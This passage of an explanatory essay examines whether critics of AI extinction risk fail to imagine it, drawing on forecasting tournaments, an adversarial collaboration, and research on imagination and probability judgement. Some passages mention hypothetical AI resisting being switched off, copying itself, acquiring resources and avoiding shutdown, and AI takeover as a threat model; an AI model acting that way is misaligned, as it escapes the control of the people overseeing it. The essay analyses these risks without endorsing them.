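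Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Those who had read Aschenbrenner's alarming scenario answered much like those who had read the *Wired* article. Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to revise their beliefs. But only 87 respondents got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. They also spent less than five minutes reading. We can conclude only that a short passage doesn't produce a large and immediate change of mind. Even that would be surprising if most doubters lacked only a brief introduction to the argument.

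General passages may also fail because they don't answer the reader's own objection, as experiments on conspiracy theories suggest. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) cites earlier work in which people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell substantially and durably after a conversation with an AI that offered evidence against their particular belief. In the new experiment, this worked even when people thought they were talking to a human.

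A similar conversation might change the minds of people who doubt an existential risk. However, a conspiracy theory usually makes claims about the past that records can contradict, while no record can settle what an AI will do in 2070. Even if an essay or conversation changed many minds, that would show only that it was persuasive. If a skilled advocate could lower people's estimates as easily as raise them, neither change would tell us much about the risk.

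### Four months of argument

Some doubters have had far longer than five minutes to consider the risk. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people whose probability forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Superforecasters and experts worked in teams together, as promised in the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*.

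The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports median estimates for extinction caused by AI of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

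Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, on questions too distant for a wrong answer to embarrass them. The researchers found signs of this among the people most worried about AI, whose forecasts were particularly extreme for the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried the others were about AI in the long run. Misjudging what other people believe is also a failure of imagination, though it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

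Scott Alexander offered another explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Some participants' accounts support this. One wrote in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that feedback from others often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten almost everything except his notes, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

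The gap between the groups may partly reflect which experts took part, as well as what experts know. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has done much to promote concern about existential risk. One reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

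By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

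This counts against the superforecasters' judgement of AI, and anyone who doubted the risk mainly because they expected slow progress should now doubt it less. But the superforecasters don't underestimate technology in general. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the experts were further off. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. People who forecast the near future well gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than those who forecast it badly. The early results therefore give little guidance about whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

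### Two months on AI alone

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project tested Alexander's suggestion more directly. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The other 11 participants were worried about AI, and most had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk that also funded the study.

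The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most of them put questions to specialists from organisations including the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics also took longer over each question and met deadlines more often. People who hadn't bothered to think about the risk would be unlikely to put in this much effort, though both sides were paid for most of their time.

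| Question | Median worried participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
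| Chance within 1,000 years that AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The small fall in the worried side's estimates may not have been due to the discussions. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

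To see whether the two sides understood each other, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics gave much the same arguments for concern as the worried participants did: progress has been fast, controlling AI is technically hard, instrumental convergence is likely, and competition makes developers careless. One sceptic adopted the worried side's tone as well, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". The worried participants described the sceptics' case equally well: extinction would need many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the evidence is mostly theoretical, and people would probably have time to correct their mistakes.

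These sceptics had considered the risk, so the charge was false in their case. The study can't show how many other sceptics are like them, because the researchers chose people who reasoned well and were willing to cooperate. The researchers also made the judgment that the summaries matched. Some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument.

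The sceptics were as confident as the worried participants that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but they thought of more ways this might not end in extinction. The last few per cent of tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, or civilisation might collapse and recover. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or they had agreed not to. The median worried participant gave this a 4% chance.

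Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real systems do dangerous things.

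The difference shows in how each side would respond to the same news. Suppose that by 2030 there were a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it believed would work. The median worried participant's estimated risk of an existential catastrophe would drop from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Most sceptics would also keep their estimates unchanged if several leading safety researchers halved theirs. The sceptics had never based their estimates on those researchers' opinions, so they had little reason to lower them when the researchers did.

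The question most likely to bring the two sides closer was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. If one did, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1%, ten times their estimate without such a finding, but they gave the finding only a 1% chance. The worried side gave it a 25% chance, and without it their median estimate of the risk would fall to about 23%. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

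Such stubborn disagreement also occurs in fields other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2026 survey of scholars who had completed such collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief and 24% reported none. Another 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory had proved right under some conditions. A forecast for 2100 offers fewer chances for such findings, since the two sides can't run an experiment to find out who is right.

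### Testing a particular critic

These averages can't show whether the charge is true of a particular person. Even if most AI researchers knew nothing about instrumental convergence, an accuser would still have to find out whether this critic knew about it. A critic can restate the argument, name the step that fails and say what would change their mind, but all three are easy to do badly, so each needs a standard. Rosenberg and colleagues include restating the argument and saying what would change one's mind among the rules of adversarial collaboration, in which both sides must agree on the evidence beforehand.

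A critic's restatement of the argument should satisfy people who believe it. For AI, it should explain why a machine might resist being switched off without hating anyone or being conscious. A summary in which robots become evil doesn't pass. But believers shouldn't have an unlimited veto, because they could reject every summary whose author remains unconvinced. It would be fairer to mix the critic's summary with several by believers, remove the names, and see whether other believers can tell which one the critic wrote.

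The reader who asked how a paperclip machine would learn to manipulate people named a step he expected to fail, and so did the sceptics who said that killing everyone is hard. A critic who says only that the scenario has too many steps is less informative. If there are five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%. The critic needs to say roughly how likely the steps are, and should also consider whether the catastrophe could happen another way.

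The evidence that would change a critic's mind has to be something people could observe before the catastrophe, and the critic should say how much difference it would make. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration would have put the risk at 0.22% if METR reported the dangerous abilities and at 0.196% if it didn't, so the evidence would have made little difference. A small change can be reasonable. Another sceptic argued that the abilities might be feeble and that discovering them would probably make people strengthen their safeguards. It is also worth asking the people who give warnings what would change their minds, and who would judge whether it had happened. Experts chosen by the worried side were to judge whether there was a theoretical solution to alignment.

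A critic who fails these tests may not have had time to study the risk, and may still have a sound reason to doubt it. Most people can't explain how a particular perpetual-motion machine is supposed to work, but they can reject it because energy is conserved.

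## How imagining an event changes its judged likelihood

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how imagining an event affects people's estimates of its likelihood, mostly with elections, illnesses and cars that won't start. In many of these experiments, people who imagined an event came to think it more likely, although they had learned nothing new about it. When the event was hard to imagine, trying to picture it could make it seem less likely. These findings are relevant because people who tell a critic to imagine a catastrophe usually assume that picturing it would improve the critic's judgement.

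### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this habit the availability heuristic in *Availability* and studied it in experiments with 877 people. In one task, people judged whether R is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. More than two-thirds chose the first, according to Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic*, although R is more common in third place. We are used to sorting words by their first letter, so words that begin with R are easier to think of. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists a successful 2016 replication of this result with about 2,900 participants.

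Judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind works most of the time, because common things are usually easier to recall. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example easy or hard to think of.

Nobody can recall an example of human extinction, so anyone who judges its likelihood by how easily examples come to mind has to construct one. Constructing examples causes its own errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many committees could be formed from a group of ten people. People thought there were more possible committees of two than of eight, because small committees are easier to picture. There are actually 45 of each, since every choice of two members leaves out eight.

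In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "simulation heuristic" to the related habit of judging an outcome by how easily we can imagine a story that leads to it. They described two travellers who reach the airport in the same car, half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, while the other was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone they asked thought the second traveller would be more upset. Both travellers had expected to miss their flights, but it is easier to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than thirty.

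How easily someone can imagine an event depends on their background as well as on the facts. A virologist can probably picture an escaped virus in more detail than a runaway computer program, and the opposite is probably true of a programmer, but we can't infer from this which is more likely to kill everyone.

### What imagining does to an estimate

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment run before the 1976 American presidential election, in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did students who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team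 would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

Some of Carroll's students also had to explain how the imagined outcome came about, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. This suggests that picturing the outcome was enough to change students' predictions, even if they found no new reason to expect it.

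Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported similar results in 1982 for more personal events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, according to *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of work from 1985). Gregory's team also asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television, and told others about its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy* (Gaesser, 2013) reports that the homeowners' own estimates of whether they would subscribe predicted what they did two to three months later. Imagining cable television may have made subscribing more likely because people can choose to subscribe, but imagining an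 asteroid impact does not make one more likely.

Sherman and his colleagues then tested events that were hard to imagine. They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that its symptoms were low energy, aching muscles and headaches, which are easy to picture. Others read that the symptoms included an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system, which are harder to picture. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the hard symptoms made students think they were less likely to catch it.

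Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the charge of failed imagination. The students seem to have judged themselves less likely to get an inflamed liver because they found it hard to picture one. A critic might make the same mistake about an AI takeover, and urging the critic to try harder to picture it could make the mistake worse.

When people struggle to imagine an event, recognising their own lack of knowledge may keep them from judging it unlikely. In the experiments described in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed either 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 was hard, and people who had to do it concluded that there were few alternatives, which made the actual result seem more predictable. The effect disappeared and tended to reverse when they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.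 Someone who struggles to list ways civilisation could collapse may therefore do better to consider how much they know about power grids and food supplies before judging collapse unlikely.

Experiments on ease of recall have had mixed results. In the classic experiment, people who recalled six occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who had to recall twelve, apparently because recalling twelve was hard. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) notes that hundreds of studies have used this method and that the effect does not always appear.

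More recent evidence, though from small studies, suggests that repeatedly imagining an event makes it seem more plausible. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, which the researchers combined at random. Each student then imagined 90 encounters that might happen in the next five years, such as meeting a certain friend at a ballpark with a phone in hand. A third were to be pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. On the last day of the study, the students imagined half of the encounters once and the other half four times, and rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5.

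| Kind of encounter | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increase for neutral encounters was too small to distinguish from chance. Students whose emotional arousal rose most with repetition also tended to show the largest increases in plausibility. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a 2015 brain-imaging study of 22 people, found a similar increase, from 2.60 to 2.93.

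People who work on extinction for years picture it far more than four times, and it is an emotional subject. This very likely affects how probable they think it is, just as years of picturing a future that AI has made wonderful very likely affects other people's judgment. These experiments don't show how large the effect would be. After four repetitions, the students found the emotional encounters about as plausible as the neutral ones, so imagining them had removed an initial doubt without making them seem especially likely. Beliefs about the future also depend on more than imagery, and Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) observe that people believe more in an imagined event when it fits what they know about their own lives.

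It is harder to say whether the original experiments would replicate. FORRT's register of replication attempts lists 58 studies from the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, which published Carroll's study, but does not list his. Someone may still have repeated it without the register including the attempt. It is reassuring that several teams have found that imagining an event raises its judged likelihood, but we would also see a run of small successes if researchers had left their failures unpublished. There is less evidence that trying and failing to imagine an event lowers its judged likelihood.

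People should still consider what they learn by imagining an event. Someone who pictures how a virus might escape from a laboratory may notice a door that nobody checks, which is a reason to raise their estimate and one they can explain to a sceptic. Carroll's students had no such reason to give about Carter.

### Possibilities missing from the list

The best experimental support for the charge of failed imagination comes from *Fault Trees*, in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagrams sorted these reasons into branches, such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, with a last branch for "all other problems". Some people saw the full diagram and others saw one with three branches missing. Both groups then estimated how many of 100 failures would belong to each branch.

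People who saw the shorter diagram should have put the missing causes under "all other problems". Going by the estimates of people who saw the full diagram, that branch should have risen from about 8 failures in 100 to about 47, but it rose only to 14. Experienced mechanics did better but still raised it only about half as much as they should have.

Some of this may have been sensible, because people might assume that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes and that anything missing was rare. That explanation is less convincing for the mechanics, who knew about the missing causes from their own work and still gave them too little weight.

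A person who lists the ways humanity could end, and forgets engineered pandemics, will probably assign too little probability to "anything else" and so underestimate the total risk. People can also overestimate the risk if they list ways a catastrophe could happen but forget the ways people might stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor say those who fear AI make this mistake.

The way people divide up a list matters too. According to *Fault trees*, a cause seemed more important when the researchers split it into two branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B)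 is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Unpacking an event means splitting it into named ways it could occur. This usually raises its support, because the names remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those they had considered more vivid. Suppose people judge whether a death was a homicide or an accident, and homicide has a support of 20 and accident 60. The judged probability of homicide is its share of the total support, 20/80, or 25%. If replacing "homicide" with "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" raises its support to 30, the probability becomes 30/90, or about 33%, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Unpacking "accident" instead would have lowered the probability of homicide.

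The higher estimate is sometimes more accurate. Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. Students who considered natural causes as a whole put them at 58% of deaths, while separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The true figure was over 90%, so unpacking the category into specific causes improved the estimate. For unnatural causes, unpacking raised the estimate from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of under 10%.

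Hearing a list of dangers may raise a person's estimate of extinction risk, but we can't tell from the rise alone whether the old estimate was too low or the new one is too high. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI thought of more ways AI could develop without causing extinction. That would tend to lower their estimates, and this change could also be either a correction or a mistake.

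Psychologists later found an exception to the unpacking effect, in which naming atypical examples could lower the judged probability of the whole category. If the first examples of an AI catastrophe that someone hears involve paperclips and strawberries, that person may judge the general danger less likely than if they had heard no examples.

### Detail that makes a story convincing

A story usually becomes more convincing as its author adds detail, but its probability can only fall or stay the same. For two events A and B, the chance that both happen can't exceed the chance that A happens:

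P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge the combination more likely than one of its parts.

Professional forecasters are susceptible too. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman questioned two groups of analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. The second group's estimates were higher, averaging about 0.47% against 0.14%, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

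The question that mentioned the invasion gave analysts a cause for the break. Analysts who saw the other question had to think of causes themselves, and they seem to have thought of too few. No analyst contradicted himself, since each saw only one question, but the two sets of estimates cannot both be right.

In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, 89% of students who read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Researchers have replicated this result, but the effect did not appear with another character, James, so whether people commit the fallacy depends on the material.

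Imagining an event vividly can also distort what people will pay for protection. Yudkowsky cites a study of business students about to travel to Bangkok. On average, they would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights, and only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which included everything the other two covered. A government could make the same mistake by spending heavily against one vivid plot and neglecting hospitals and emergency services that would help in any disaster.

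Reassuring stories can also be too detailed. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who dismisses the danger of nanotechnological war because they expect a UN commission to develop the technology first and prevent it from spreading until someone has built a defence against every accident and attack. Each step may sound sensible, but the reassurance fails if any step fails.

People also tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance of all seven is about 48%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 52%. Yudkowsky concludes that extinction is easy to underestimate because it could happen in many separate ways. This argument applies to the total probability of extinction and doesn't support any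 one detailed story of how it would happen.

### When every scenario seems likely

Considering more scenarios to make up for a poor imagination can lead people to overestimate how likely those scenarios are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose later tournaments identified the superforecasters, describes trying this with political experts. Specialists on Canada and Japan thought through various ways those countries' futures might unfold, including the possible secession of Quebec. As they considered more scenarios in more detail, they judged more of them likely. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%, so at least some were too high.

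Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their imagination could be a weakness. The exercises inflated their estimates more than hedgehogs', apparently because foxes were so willing to see how each story might come true. Hedgehogs found it easier to dismiss scenarios that did not fit their theory.

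In a hypothetical example, a specialist gives Quebec a 30% chance of leaving Canada and a 70% chance of staying. She then considers three routes to secession and gives each 20%, for a total of 60%. She gives two ways of staying 50% and 40%, for a total of 90%. Together these make 150%, so she scales everything down to reach 100%, which leaves secession at 40%. Secession has gained ten points without any news from Quebec. Considering separate scenarios doubled its estimate but raised the estimate for staying by less than a third, and scaling both down by the same proportion did not undo that advantage.

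Someone estimating the risk of extinction might give ten causes 2% each, for a total of nearly 20%, but say 5% if asked about extinction as a whole. They may not notice the inconsistency because the total is below 100%. They could check for it by writing down an overall estimate before listing the causes. It would also help to spend as long considering the ways humanity might survive.

Failing to think of a risk can lead people to underestimate it, but picturing it vividly can lead them to overestimate it. Someone who accuses a critic of failing to imagine a risk should therefore check whether picturing it vividly has inflated their own estimate.

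### Stories as a source of what we can imagine

Much of what people picture when they think about the end of the world comes from fiction. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that this produces a "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. Humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no heroes, makes a poor film, so few people have seen one about it. Bostrom thought this ending might be much more probable than a robot invasion that human heroes fight off at the last moment, and yet seem too far-fetched to take seriously.

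He proposed correcting for this by giving more credence to dull possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thought this would shift probability towards the existential risks that are hardest to turn into a story, and might raise the total risk. The first claim is stronger than the second, because survival can be dull too. Few films show engineers fixing a fault so early that the danger comes to nothing, so the correction could also give more credence to outcomes like that.

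Bostrom's argument is conditional, and the evidence on how the media affect people's estimates is mixed. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 2010 experiment by Karyn Riddle in which students watched different amounts of violent television. Those who saw violent programmes most often and in the most vivid form gave much higher estimates of crime and police immorality.

A famous result about news coverage, however, has not held up. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimate undramatic ones such as diabetes, matching the pattern of newspaper coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, compared their data with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media exaggerated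 dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates were reliably distorted in this way only in the original American study. The combined data suggested that people do not generally make this mistake, and that they rely more on deaths among people they know than on media coverage.

This suggests that people judging ordinary dangers can allow for where their examples come from. It is less reassuring about extinction, because nobody knows anyone who has been through it. Without such experience to weigh against the films, people may rely on them more, though Pachur's data can't show whether they do.

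Films could distort views of AI in both directions. In *The Terminator*, a military computer becomes conscious, starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots after the survivors, who fight back. A viewer who takes the film as a guide may fear robots with guns and overlook a system that does harm without a body or any hatred of people. The viewer may also expect the danger to be obvious and the survivors to have a chance. A critic who finds the film silly may think the argument for AI risk is equally silly, although that argument does not depend on machines being conscious.

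Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, complained in a 2007 essay that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people usually responded first by mentioning the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called it a fallacy to generalise from fictional evidence. Screenwriters choose events to hold an audience, so a film is not a sample of what might happen, and a hundred films about murderous robots are no more evidence of danger than one. He objected even to starting a discussion from a film, because people then argue about how far the future will differ from it instead of starting from what they know.

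The same rule applies to anyone who finds the film reassuring or ridiculous. A friendly or badly written robot on screen does not show that real robots will be safe. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias' *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* suggests that when we find something easy to imagine, we should ask where the picture came from and trust it no more than we trust that source to be unbiased.

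## Not being able to picture how a catastrophe would happen

Someone who says "I can't see how that could happen" may have looked for a way it could happen and found none, or may have seen a reason it can't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that his colleagues often confuse the two, "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity". He was writing about the mind, but Rutherford made the same mistake about atomic energy.

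Stephen Yablo drew the distinction more precisely in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993). In his account, a person can conceive of something if they can imagine a situation in which they take it to be true. It is inconceivable to them if it seems false in every situation they can imagine. Many claims are neither conceivable nor inconceivable. One example is the claim that Goldbach's conjecture is false, which means that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Anyone can picture a computer printing out a supposed exception, but they haven't imagined a real one unless they have worked out that no two primes add up to that number. So they can't conceive of the conjecture being false, but they haven't seen that it must be true either.

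Most people who can't picture a virus or a machine killing everyone have found no contradiction in the idea. They just can't complete the picture, which is not enough to call the event impossible. A critic who says that the feared machine would break a law of physics, however, is claiming to see why it is impossible, and other people can check whether the critic is right.

Being able to imagine a catastrophe doesn't prove that it is possible, either. Peter van Inwagen argued in *Modal Epistemology* (1998) that we know plenty about everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood on the other side of the room, but that our judgement fails us far from everyday life. His example is transparent iron. Someone might picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holding up a clear lump. But to imagine transparent iron itself, they would have to work out how iron atoms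 could be arranged to let light through, in about as much detail as a physicist would need. Similarly, someone who pictures ruined cities and a computer in charge of them has imagined the result of a takeover, but not how it could come about.

Yablo and van Inwagen were writing about possibility in the broadest sense. People who assess a risk also need to know whether it could happen with the materials and time available, and how likely that is. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how much people's intuitions about this differ. He asked many people whether an all-knowing oracle could supply a simple recipe for a device that destroys the world, which a bright teenager could build with $10,000 and a month to spare. Many couldn't conceive of such a recipe. Others found it easy, often because they had heard stories about something similar,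 but Nielsen points out that science fiction is also full of convincing ways to travel faster than light.

He was more worried that quite a few imaginative scientists with a long view of technology found such recipes plausible. They knew how unlikely fire or superconductivity would have seemed to anyone who had never come across it. This is some evidence, but it comes from informal conversations and, like Clarke's examples, relies on unlikely-sounding things that turned out to be real.

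### What a failed search is worth

A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias calls arguing from what one can't imagine "argument by failed search". The description is useful because we can calculate how much a failed search should lower our estimate of a danger. If 100 of 1,000 suspected dangers really have a route to catastrophe, a search that finds nine routes in ten will find 90 and miss 10. It will also find nothing for the 900 dangers that have no route. Of the 910 dangers for which the search finds nothing, 10 are real, so the chance that any one of them has a route falls from 10% to about 1.1%. If the search finds only one route in ten, it will miss 90, and the chance will fall only to 90 in 990, or about 9.1%.

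In general, let *p* be the probability that a route exists before anyone looks, and *d* the probability that the search finds it if it exists. Assume for now that the searcher never mistakes a dead end for a route. After an empty search, the probability that a route exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The numerator is the chance that there is a route to catastrophe and the searcher missed it. The denominator is the chance of finding nothing, whether or not such a route exists.

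| Chance of a route before searching | After an empty search with *d* = 10% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 90% | *d* = 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Someone who starts out 50% confident that a route to catastrophe exists, then searches well and finds none, ends up at 9.1%. So does someone who starts at 10% and barely looks. Both can say "I looked and found nothing" and agree on the remaining probability, although only the first has learned much from looking. The probability of the catastrophe itself is lower, because someone or something still has to take the route.

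How strongly a critic's "I can't see how" counts as evidence therefore depends on their *d*, which people can measure in some fields. Software testers sometimes plant errors in a program to see how many their colleagues catch. If the colleagues catch eight in ten, they probably catch about 80% of the real errors too, provided the planted ones are no easier to spot. Astronomers can tell that they have found most asteroids of a given size when nearly every one a survey picks up is already in the catalogue. With extinction, we can't test people by planting ways it could happen, so we have to guess *d* from how they searched.

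A few minutes' thought by someone outside the field has a *d* close to zero, while months of work by people who know the relevant science and would be pleased to find something might have a high one. Rutherford was an expert, but his *d* was low because nobody had yet discovered fission.

Many poor searches can add up to a good one if they are independent. Each empty search multiplies the odds that a route exists by 1 − *d*, so about 22 independent searches with a *d* of 10% lower the odds as much as one with a *d* of 90%. But if 22 experts trained in the same departments all overlook the same thing, together they learn little more than one of them would alone. It therefore makes sense to ask people from different fields, and to ask them before they hear one another's answers.

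A route to catastrophe that is hard for a critic to find is also hard for a terrorist to find, which is some reassurance about deliberate attacks. It is no reassurance about accidents, which can happen without anyone finding the route in advance, or about an adversary who can search much better than the critic. Nielsen discusses Ice-9, a form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more Ice-9. A crumb of it freezes the oceans. One argument against the existence of such a substance is that water molecules have been jostling into every sort of arrangement since the oceans formed, so a seed crystal would have turned up by now. The jostling amounts to a random search that failed. As Nielsen says, this makes it unlikely that Ice-9 will form by chance in the next thousand years. It shows much less about whether someone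 could design it, because even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules may be too improbable ever to have occurred by chance.

People who look for ways a catastrophe could happen can also find ones that aren't real. The philosopher David Thorstad, a persistent critic of high estimates of existential risk, made this point in *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. When they suggested that it was worth sifting through many strange claims for the few true ones, he replied that it depends on how likely he is to recognize a true claim and how likely he is to mistake a false one for true.

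Suppose a searcher finds a route to catastrophe in 90% of the cases where one exists, but also "finds" one in 30% of the cases where none does. If the prior probability that a route exists is 10%, a find raises it only to 25%, because 1,000 searches would produce 90 real finds and 270 false ones. Finding nothing lowers it to about 1.6%. A searcher who can make anything sound dangerous has a false-find rate near 100%, so a find from them is almost no evidence that a route exists.

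Failing to find a way to prevent a catastrophe should be judged in the same way as failing to find a way one could happen. Nielsen grew up expecting several disasters that didn't come, and he concluded that pessimists often confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". In the 1970s many people saw no way to prevent calamitous growth in the world's population. Urbanisation, birth control and better food production have mostly removed that fear, and some people now worry that the population will shrink. Someone who can't see how people would control an advanced AI should therefore ask how thoroughly anyone has looked for a way.

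### The chess analogy

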